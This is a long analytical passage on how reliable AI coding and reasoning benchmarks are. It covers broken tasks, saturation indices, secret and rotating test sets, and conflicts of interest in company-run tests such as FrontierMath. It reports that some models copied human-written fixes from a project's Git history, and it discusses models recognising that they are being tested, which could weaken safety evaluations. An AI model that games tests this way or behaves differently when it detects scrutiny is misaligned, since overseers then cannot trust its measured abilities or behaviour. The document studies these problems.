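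The record score is higher than the share of sound tasks. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 passes came from broken tasks. If 249 were broken, as the engineers counted, only 482 were sound, and at least 105 passes came from broken tasks. These are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of them, it must have passed 109 of the 200 broken tasks, or 153 of the 249.

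Lenient tests explain only some of this, because there were too few of them. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers chose most often was "checks too little". Even if the model passed all of these, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault was something else, such as a strict test or a misleading description. The agents counted 30 tasks with lenient tests, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults.

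A model can pass a task of that kind without having seen the answer. It may guess the function name that the tests expect by following the naming pattern in the rest of the project, which is a real programming skill. But a model that passes by writing two spaces when the instructions say one has probably seen the answer.

### Answers in the project's history

Some models could look up the answer instead of remembering it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* covers an audit by Datacurve, a company with its own coding benchmark. The audit found that the standard set-up for SWE-Bench Pro included each project's full Git history, a record of every change to the project. That history contained the human-written fix, and Datacurve caught Claude models reading it.

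In June 2026 the research firm Artificial Analysis removed its selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks from its index of coding agents, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the project history. The firm replaced the tasks with DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76 on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

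Replacing one of the index's three tests changed the order of two leading products. This is a problem for the argument that benchmark rankings hold even when scores are inflated. Copying by only some models would explain the change, but DeepSWE also has different tasks and grading, so copying may not be the only cause.

For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, hid the project history and blocked access to GitHub so that models could not copy solutions. GPT-5.4 then scored 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's own tool, compared with OpenAI's reported 57.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in a simple harness, higher than Anthropic's reported 53.4%. So copying can't have produced much of the published score for these two models. The harness made a larger difference. GPT-5.4 lost another four points in the simple harness compared with Codex, and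 GPT-5 lost about 25.

CAIS could not block what the models had learned in training, and the companies know that this matters too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention signs of memorisation in notes on the SWE-Bench Pro scores in their announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Replies from the benchmarks' makers

The SWE-bench researchers worked with OpenAI on the Verified version and have not withdrawn their support for it. In June 2026 they still offered its 500 tasks "for reliable evaluation" on the SWE-bench website. But their newer work has moved away from fixing reported bugs. In CodeClash, from November 2025, models get goals instead of tasks, and in ProgramBench, from May 2026, they write whole programs from scratch.

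Scale AI does not appear to have publicly answered OpenAI's July audit. A commenter on the LessWrong post said they had audited the entire set, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this on the benchmark's GitHub page but got no reply. Deng and colleagues had conceded in their paper that a correct solution might fail the original tests, and said that a grader should ideally accept any valid one.

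### How much of the rise was real

The two audits make it possible to calculate how much of the rise the broken tasks could account for. For a given score, a model's result on the sound tasks is lowest if it passed every broken task and highest if it passed as few broken tasks as the score allows. The table uses 82 broken tasks for Verified and the engineers' count of 249 for Pro.

| Result | Score | Share of sound tasks solved, at least | Share of sound tasks solved, at most |
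|---|---|---|---|
| Verified: GPT-4o, August 2024 | 33.2% | 20% | 40% |
| Verified: best model, February 2026 | 80.9% | 77% | 97% |
| Pro: GPT-5 at medium effort, with a $2 limit | 23.3% | 0% | 35% |
| Pro: Claude Sonnet 4.5, without that limit | 43.6% | 14% | 66% |
| Pro: best model by July 2026 | 80.3% | 70% | 100% |

On Verified, the share of sound tasks solved rose from at most 40% to at least 77%, so broken tasks cannot explain most of the improvement, even on the least favourable assumptions.

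The evidence from Pro is weaker, because OpenAI's starting figure of 23.3% makes the rise look too steep. That figure matches the score Deng and colleagues gave for GPT-5 at medium effort when they limited spending to $2. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under that limit but 42.7% in their main results. The best model in those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise to 80.3% is 37 points instead of 57. If Sonnet 4.5 failed every broken task and the later model passed all of them, the rise on the sound tasks would be only 4 points, from 66% to 70%. This is the least favourable case, so the real rise is probably a good deal larger.

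These limits apply only to the broken tasks. A model can also memorise the fix for a sound task, and the calculation would count that as ability. Better harnesses account for another part of the rise, though customers benefit from those too.

Results on newer tests suggest that a large part of the rise in scores reflected real ability. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned, so models had no published fixes to memorise. Agents work on the tasks without internet access. Leading models still do well, which they would not if they had only memorised old fixes.

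Memorised fixes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise on Verified up to the mid-70s, but they could account for all of the last six points. Neither audit addresses METR's objection that maintainers might reject a patch that passes every test.

### Data that would separate ability from exposure

Scale AI already holds the most useful evidence. It could run one model that finished training before the public tasks came out and one recent model on both the public and the held-out set, using the same harness. If P is a model's score on the public tasks and H its score on the held-out ones, then

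$$\text{gain from exposure}=(P_{\text{new}}-H_{\text{new}})-(P_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the old model scores 40% on the public tasks and 38% on held-out tasks that nobody outside Scale AI has seen, and the new model scores 80% and 68%. The old model's 2-point gap shows that the held-out tasks are slightly harder. The new model's gap is 12 points, so about 10 points of its 40-point improvement on the public tasks came from exposure to them. The other 30 points carried over to the held-out tasks.

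Testing only one generation of models would not be enough, because a gap between public and commercial scores can have several causes. In 2025 GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of company code, but a model that had seen the public projects in training would produce the same pattern. The two runs may also have had different spending limits.

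The held-out tasks come from open-source projects, so a model may have trained on that code, including the repairs, even though Scale AI never published the tasks. Only the commercial set avoids this problem. The held-out tasks were also made in the same way as the public ones, so many of them are probably broken too, and someone would need to check them before using them.

If OpenAI published its verdict on each task, anyone could recalculate old and new scores on the sound tasks alone, and the wide ranges in the table would become single figures. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI released the overall findings of both audits without these verdicts, and argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail and a second score on the cleaner part of the test.

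Tests on private code are starting to appear. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on code licensed from companies, covering work such as billing and tax calculations. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and it can't show how fast ability has risen unless its makers also run models from 2024 and 2025 on them.

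## Do age, secrecy or new questions decide how long a test lasts?

OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months and recommended SWE-Bench Pro for about five. Tests in other fields have also quickly stopped being useful. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, that tests meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". She also reports a security company founder's claim that his AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure.

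A test might stop being useful because developers have had years to work on it, because its questions are public, or because the questions never change. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for the explanation that best fits 60 text-based benchmarks, most of them taken from the reports that large AI companies publish with new models.

### An index of saturation

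Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its top models score too close together to be told apart statistically and are near the highest score that anyone can reach in practice. If the top models are close together but well below that limit, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may still score clearly higher on it later. They do not use human performance as the limit, because many tests have no good human score to compare with and models that have passed the human score can still differ from each other.

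Their index S uses the scores of the best model and the fifth-best, written s₁ and s₅:

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE},\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

Here n is the number of questions, and SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary if the test had different questions. S is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

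In ordinary statistics α would be 1, so that every question counts. But the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the researchers worried that the huge ones would look unsaturated because of their size alone. They set α to 0.5, which treats a test of 500 questions as if it had √500, or about 22. Suppose that the best model on a 500-question test scores 80.9% and the fifth-best scores 78%:

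| α | Questions counted | SE | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 57 points | 0.05 | 0.997 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the default) | 22 | 12.1 points | 0.24 | 0.94 | Very high |
| 1 | 500 | 2.6 points | 1.14 | 0.28 | Low |

The scores are the same in every row, so the label depends on a choice the researchers made. They tested how much such choices matter across all 60 benchmarks. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the benchmarks in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% kept the same label. Changing it to 0 gave a correlation of 0.88, and 23.3% kept their label. Using the third-best model instead of the fifth gave a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% kept their label. The researchers note that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring label. Their study is therefore better evidence for comparing kinds of test than for counting how many tests are saturated.

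The index also does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the practical limit. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of tasks, has an S of 0.99 because its top five models are within 1.1 points of each other, all at about 79%. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, has an S of 0.92, and its top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. Both count as very highly saturated on the index, although models could still gain about 20 points on LiveBench and almost nothing on MATH-500.

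### Age, size and popularity

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a trend that is not statistically significant by itself. The difference is small partly because so many new tests are already saturated. The selection may also hide some of the effect of age, because the study included only benchmarks with up-to-date results, and people tend to stop running tests that no longer separate models.

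Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a model that included age, number of questions, popularity, secrecy, answer format and several other properties. Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Tests were more saturated if they were older or had fewer questions.

Longer tests rate as less saturated partly because the index's formula includes the number of questions. When scores are near 80%, a 500-question test counts as highly saturated if the fifth-best model is within about 7 points of the best. For a 10,000-question test, the gap has to be within about 3.4 points. But longer tests also separate similar models better, so a benchmark maker can extend a test's life somewhat by adding questions.

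The effect of age has at least two possible causes. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for the same target until their models' scores converge. But models have also improved in general, which would have made an old test easier even if nobody had trained for it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

The researchers found only weak evidence that attention makes benchmarks saturate. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they also tended to be older. After the researchers controlled for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that if there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. The correlation between saturation and the number of company reports that mentioned a benchmark was only 0.05.

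This is some evidence, though not strong, against a simple version of the argument, in which a test wears out because people cite it. With about 60 benchmarks, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from zero to about 0.45. A benchmark taken from company reports also had to appear in at least five of them, so the study mostly compared well-known tests with very well-known ones.

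An earlier study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), did include obscure benchmarks. It collected results for 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that tracked record scores. About half had results from fewer than three dates. Many tests never saturate because hardly anyone uses them. Who made a test may affect how widely it is used. Half of a sample of 20 popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of 20 unpopular ones.

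Ott and colleagues also sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Roughly speaking, 460 rose steadily, 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed almost flat for a while, then rose sharply. A maker who retires a test as soon as scores stop rising may therefore be too hasty. But the website had only about a third of all record results, so some flat stretches may only reflect missing results.

Some popular precautions made no clear difference in the study by Akhtar and colleagues. Tests that require a written answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones mostly because they were 16 months younger on average.

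### Secret questions

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks either, and they advise makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. Even if secrecy halved a test's chance of being highly saturated, from 48% to 24%, at least two of the four private tests would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time, and the two groups would look alike.

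A recent competition is more informative, though it is only one case. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, some of which the organisers keep private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that four teams passed 85%. Secrecy did not keep the test hard, because it could only stop entrants from learning the answers, not from getting better at the puzzles.

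But secrecy makes the high score more convincing, because an entrant cannot reach 91% on unseen puzzles by memorising answers. The winning system must be able to solve new puzzles of this type, though that may not amount to general reasoning, which the puzzles are supposed to test.

Keeping questions secret has become more useful now that many models can search the web during a test and find published answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found that this could raise scores by up to 4% on six sets of mostly medical questions. That is much less than the 15% drop in the experiment that Reiter cites, so the effect varies considerably between models and tests.

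Finding answers online does not always raise a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. A weaker model would have had more to gain. Wang and colleagues recommend testing such systems in a closed environment, which prevents them from finding the answers but also makes the test less like ordinary use.

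Even when the questions are secret, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), 12 models had to tell records of tests from records of real use, and they scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites an earlier study in which the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), larger models are better at this.

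A model's ability to recognise a test probably matters little in mathematics, because recognising the test does not supply the answers. It could matter a great deal for a safety test, which is supposed to show how a model behaves when nobody is checking. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour.

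### Four remedies

Benchmark makers have four main ways to keep a test useful for longer, and they can combine them:

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Main cost | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only clear improvements | Tuning to small, lucky gains on a hidden test | Training on similar questions | Small real gains do not show | Easy, because the questions stay the same |
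| Use dated questions | Answers memorised in training | Answers on the web | A constant supply of new questions | Difficult, because new questions may be harder or easier |
| Rotate hidden sets | Memorised answers, web search and tuning to one set | Training on similar questions | New questions for each round, and an organiser whom entrants trust | Difficult, unless old models retake the test |
| Have experts write hard tasks | Early saturation | Memorised answers, if the tasks are public | Many hours of skilled work | Easy until the makers replace the tasks |

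None of them can stop a test from becoming too easy once models have mastered the subject.

### Publishing only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed the first remedy for a problem in competitions like those on Kaggle, where the scores that entrants see after each submission leak information about the hidden answers. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sets of random answers, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. By a rough calculation, the combined answers would score about 61% on the leaderboard, but the entrant would still get only 50% on new questions.

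The Ladder prevents most of this by showing a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a margin:

$$\text{shown}_t=\begin{cases}\text{score}_t & \text{if }\text{score}_t>\text{shown}_{t-1}+\text{margin}\\ \text{shown}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the best score so far is 70% and the margin is 1 point, a submission that scores 72% shows as 72%, but one that scores 70.6% shows as 70%, and the entrant cannot tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions and n questions, the leaderboard's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3). When a leaderboard shows every score, the kind of attack described above can produce an error that grows like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by 10, but multiplies the Ladder's limit by only about 1.26.

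Blum and Hardt also offer a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If the submissions disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.4 points, and the leaderboard won't show any smaller gain, even a real one. This comparison is more sensitive than the saturation index, which is calculated as if the two models had answered different questions. If the models in the earlier example, which scored 80.9% and 78%, also disagreed on 10% of the questions, the gap would be about two standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of significance.

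Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few teams in the top ten swapping places. But that competition had little overfitting, so the trial shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

Entrants can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed to keep the error below a given level rises in proportion to the number of accounts. If an entrant uses ten accounts, the organiser needs ten times as many questions. An AI company that entered many variants of a model under different names would have a similar advantage.

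The Ladder also requires the organiser to do the grading. Language model developers can download most benchmarks and score their own models as often as they like, so a rule about publishing scores does not limit what they learn from the test.

### Dated questions

LiveCodeBench, which supplied some of the tasks for ImpossibleBench, uses the second remedy. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each. They score a model only on problems published after its training data ends, so it cannot have memorised them.

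The dates also help reveal contamination. A DeepSeek model scored much lower on LeetCode contest problems released after August 2023 than on earlier ones. GPT-4o's scores fell on problems released after October 2023, and those of Mistral's Codestral fell on problems released after January 2024. If the contests had simply become harder, all three models should have got worse at the same time. Jain and colleagues also found models that did well on HumanEval but badly on LiveCodeBench. Most were open models that their developers had trained further, which suggests that some of this training helped mainly with HumanEval.

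Each new model makes part of the collection unusable. Only 349 of the 511 problems date from September 2023 or later, and a model with more recent training data would have fewer usable problems. To compare an old model with a new one fairly, evaluators have to rescore the old model on the problems that are new to both. Otherwise, a rise in published scores from 50% one year to 55% the next may reflect easier contests.

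Dated questions did not keep LiveCodeBench from saturating. Akhtar and colleagues give it an S of 0.77, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among "legacy" tests such as MATH-500. Jain and colleagues had left out the hardest contest problems because the models of 2024 could solve almost none of them. Leaving those problems out made it easier to compare models at the time but gave later models less room to improve.

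*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the same idea to models that search the web. It has 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was made. Without web access, every model scored below 2%, whereas models could answer from memory up to 44.5% of the questions in an older benchmark, BrowseComp. With web access, models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People solved 30% of the questions on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, so harder questions probably do not explain the drop.

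The rankings changed too. BrowseComp's rank correlation with its Chinese counterpart was 0.87, but with LiveBrowseComp it was 0.74. With only 11 models, that difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the changes in rank also depend on gaps of 3 or 4 points, not much larger than the likely error on 335 questions.

Questions like these take a lot of work to make. Three people tried to answer each one, and the makers discarded it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. For the 335 questions that survived, this check alone took at least 500 hours. Other people wrote the questions, checked the evidence, and made sure that nobody could answer them from older sources. The makers keep archived versions so that others can repeat their results, but future models may learn the facts in those versions during training. A fresh test avoids this problem, but its results are harder to compare with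 past ones.

### Rotating hidden sets

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly, for example by rotating the hidden questions. An organiser could write 1,200 questions, use 400 in each round, and publish each set afterwards so that outsiders could look for mistakes. Developers would have little time to tune their models to any one set.

Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable. Suppose model A scores 70% in the first round and model B scores 66% in the second. If A scores 60% on the second round's questions, they are about 10 points harder and B is 6 points ahead. Correcting for difficulty this way requires running A again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. It also adds error, because with 400 questions each of these scores is uncertain by more than 2 points. Reusing some old questions would make the rounds easier to compare, but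 those questions would then be exposed for longer.

Entrants also have to trust whoever holds the questions, and that may be one of their competitors.

### Harder questions from experts

Akhtar and colleagues found lower saturation among tests written by experts than among other tests of a similar age. This is their most encouraging finding about design, but the groups are small and still differ in age, and the experts may just have written harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the best model led the fifth-best by 11.4 points, which gave the test a low S of 0.22.

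The advantage may not last long. Artificial Analysis has already moved Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index. Such replacements also mean that index scores from different years may come from different tests, so a 5-point rise does not by itself show that models have improved.

Expert time is also expensive. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode spent more than 40 hours on each task, so a test of 500 such tasks would take over 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A test maker with a fixed budget has to choose between a few very hard tasks and many easier ones. Harder tasks leave models more room to improve, but having fewer tasks makes it harder to tell similar models apart.

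### When saturation means mastery

Saturation can be a good sign, because if the top models all score close to the real limit of a sound test, they may have learned what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues therefore treat saturation as neutral unless it hides differences that still matter.

We can't tell which has happened from high scores alone. The top models have almost reached 100% on MATH-500, but Akhtar and colleagues record contamination as a known problem with that test. The proofs of open problems in 2026 are better evidence that leading models have mastered competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, scores levelled off close to the limit set by its faulty tasks, so the plateau is not a sign of mastery.

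Testing models on new questions of the same kind is a more direct check. The best models of 2024 passed this check in school arithmetic by scoring about as well on the new questions in GSM1k as on the older ones in GSM8K.

A test can still be useful when the five best models all score 99%. It may show differences between small models that run on a phone, and a developer can use it to check that a new version has not lost an old ability.

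Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. This would make it harder for anyone to drop a benchmark just because a rival had taken the lead. But somebody still has to choose the rule. If the makers of the 500-question test in the earlier example promised to retire it once S reached 0.7, they would retire it under the default setting but keep it if they counted every question.

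## What AI companies gain by writing, choosing and retiring tests

A company that sells AI models may also write the tests used to evaluate them, hold the answers, choose which scores to publish and tell everyone else when to stop using a test. Companies had fewer of these powers in the 2010s, when most researchers tested their models on datasets that anyone could download, although a few institutions made the most important datasets.

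### Twelve institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, counted how often papers listed on Papers With Code used each dataset, and credited each use to the institution of the dataset's last author. Twelve institutions, companies and universities among them, accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. The researchers measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

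$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here xᵢ is the number of uses of institution i's datasets, x̄ is the average and n is the number of institutions. G is 0 if all institutions have equal shares and 1 if one institution has all the uses. G had risen above 0.80 by the end of the period. With ten institutions, G would be 0.80 if one had 82 of every 100 uses and the other nine had 2 each.

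Some concentration is useful, because researchers can only compare results if they use the same test. Large datasets also cost a lot to make, and may need material that few institutions hold, such as medical records. When a rich institution pays, other researchers can use the dataset for free. But Koch and colleagues suspect a "Matthew effect", in which a successful benchmark raises its makers' standing, which helps their next one succeed. They also worry that the makers steer research towards their own interests. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Koch and colleagues did not test whether the funding changed what researchers worked on.

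These institutions chose the tasks and the answers, but they gave up control over most of the other decisions when they put the data online. Anyone could then grade a model, publish the result or point out a mistake. When a company keeps a test private, it makes all six decisions itself.

### Retiring a test while competing on it

OpenAI withdrew its support from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and from SWE-Bench Pro in July, while its own models were competing on both. It had selected the tasks for the first and recommended the second.

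The timing of the second withdrawal looks convenient for OpenAI. By the companies' own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro by about four points. By April, Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, had reached 64.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 58.6%. OpenAI gave up the test less than three months later.

But the faults it found were real, and a LessWrong post had described some of the same kinds in February. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also cast doubt on 31 of its own model's passes. A company can have a selfish reason to look for faults and still be right about them. The greater risk is that it audits the tests it is losing but not the ones that make its models look good.

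Other companies do not have to follow OpenAI's advice. Ganhotra notes that Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 has a footnote about memorised problems in SWE-bench Verified, so Anthropic was still using the test two months after OpenAI had asked developers to stop.

OpenAI also used its withdrawals to argue for the kind of test it wanted next. In February it recommended tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, and gave its own benchmark, GDPval, as the example. In July it called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers would write specifically for models.

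### What goes at the top of a launch announcement

A company's choice of results is easiest to see when it publishes a long list but opens with a short selection. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opens with nine results, and an OpenAI model has the best listed score on every one. On BrowseComp, that model is the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro, because Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than the ordinary version.

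Tables at the end of the announcement list 37 results, including those nine. OpenAI gives a competitor's score for 24 of them, and Anthropic or Google leads on eight. None of those eight defeats is in the opening table, although eight of its nine results include a competitor. If OpenAI had drawn those eight results at random from the 24, the chance of avoiding every defeat would have been under 2%. (This is a rough figure, since some of the 24 are versions of the same test.)

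SWE-Bench Pro was among the results OpenAI left for later, though it was still recommending the test to everyone else. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5 solved more of the test's tasks in a single pass "than previous models". It solved more than OpenAI's own previous models, but not more than Opus 4.7, which had come out a week earlier.

This is ordinary advertising, and OpenAI did publish the results where its model lost, with the winners' scores beside them, further down the page. A reader learns less from the 13 results that have no competitor's score. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* also criticises the missing figures. The order of the results matters because many customers look at these scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

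### Tests that outsiders cannot run

One of the nine opening results comes from "Expert-SWE (Internal)", a coding test that only OpenAI can run. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours, but does not say in the announcement how many tasks there are or who checked them.

Outsiders need to know the number of tasks to tell whether the 4.6-point improvement is more than luck. If the test has 100 tasks and each model tried them once, the standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the improvement would probably be real.

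Anthropic did something similar with Opus 4.7. It reported scores on an "internal autonomous agentic coding evaluation" and compared the model only with its predecessor. A company making such a comparison still chooses which of its internal tests to mention, even though there is no rival to treat unfairly.

Cursor is a coding tool that offers other companies' models alongside its own Composer models. Naman Jain writes in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the tasks in its internal test, CursorBench, come from requests that Cursor's engineers made during their work. Software traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which supplies a question and a solution that the engineers accepted. Many tasks come from private code, so models are less likely to have trained on them, and Cursor updates the set every few months.

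Cursor also runs controlled experiments on its users' live work. According to Jain, rankings on CursorBench match the results of these experiments better than rankings on public benchmarks do. Comparing a test with such experiments is a good way to check its validity, but few academics could do it because it requires a product with many users.

*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) collects two objections to how Cursor evaluated its own model, Composer. First, Cursor compared Composer with the best model in each of several groups, such as "Fast Frontier", which hid how it did against any particular competitor. Second, without outside checks, a high score could reflect either general ability or a test that suits Composer. According to Epoch AI, Cursor's public leaderboard now gives results and costs for individual models. That answers the first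 objection but not the second, since outsiders still cannot inspect the private tasks.

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model. Anthropic was promoting one of its own models at the time, and Cursor was already selling a competing one. DevOps.com reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (December 2026) that Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which also owns the model developer xAI. This gives Cursor another reason to favour particular models.

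### GDPval and the judgement of professionals

OpenAI is more open about GDPval, its test of office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain that they started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of the US economy. Within each sector, they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings, which gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. The rule leaves out manual work and work that depends on talking to colleagues or using a company's own software.

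Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task about five times. To grade a model, a professional from the same occupation compares its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so the test counts a model's work as good when one professional judges it at least as good as another's.

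Two professional graders agreed only 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The grading was also not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok sometimes gave its own name.

OpenAI has published the instructions and files for 220 of the tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. It has also published an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time but did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models. The grader is built on GPT-5, so it may favour its own answers, as other model judges do. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human graders instead.

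By running the test, OpenAI also learned what the graders disliked. As the company paying them, it was the first to read their written reasons, which showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. Its researchers then wrote a long instruction telling the model to turn each document into images and check them before finishing, which raised its win rate by 5 points. The gain was real, since customers also benefit from tidier documents, and OpenAI later published both the finding and the instruction.

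### Who owned FrontierMath

OpenAI also paid for a test that many people believed was independent. Epoch AI needed a lot of money to get mathematics problems hard enough to challenge the best models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, under strict instructions to keep their problems secret.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Models at the time solved less than 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and on the same day Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

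The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding. Most had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised in a reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding, or its access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

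Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI owns the 300 problems and has the solutions too, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI also admitted that it had not consistently told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, although the contract had allowed it to.

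Besiroglu had described the held-out set as a safeguard, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. So nobody outside OpenAI had verified the 25% score, though Glazer believed it was genuine.

The verbal agreement also covered only training. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company that can run a test whenever it likes can tune its models to that test without training on any of the problems. OpenAI's competitors could not do this because they had to wait for Epoch AI to test their models. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

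Epoch AI has since been able to compare OpenAI's models on problems with and without solutions that the company holds:

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4, the hardest | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
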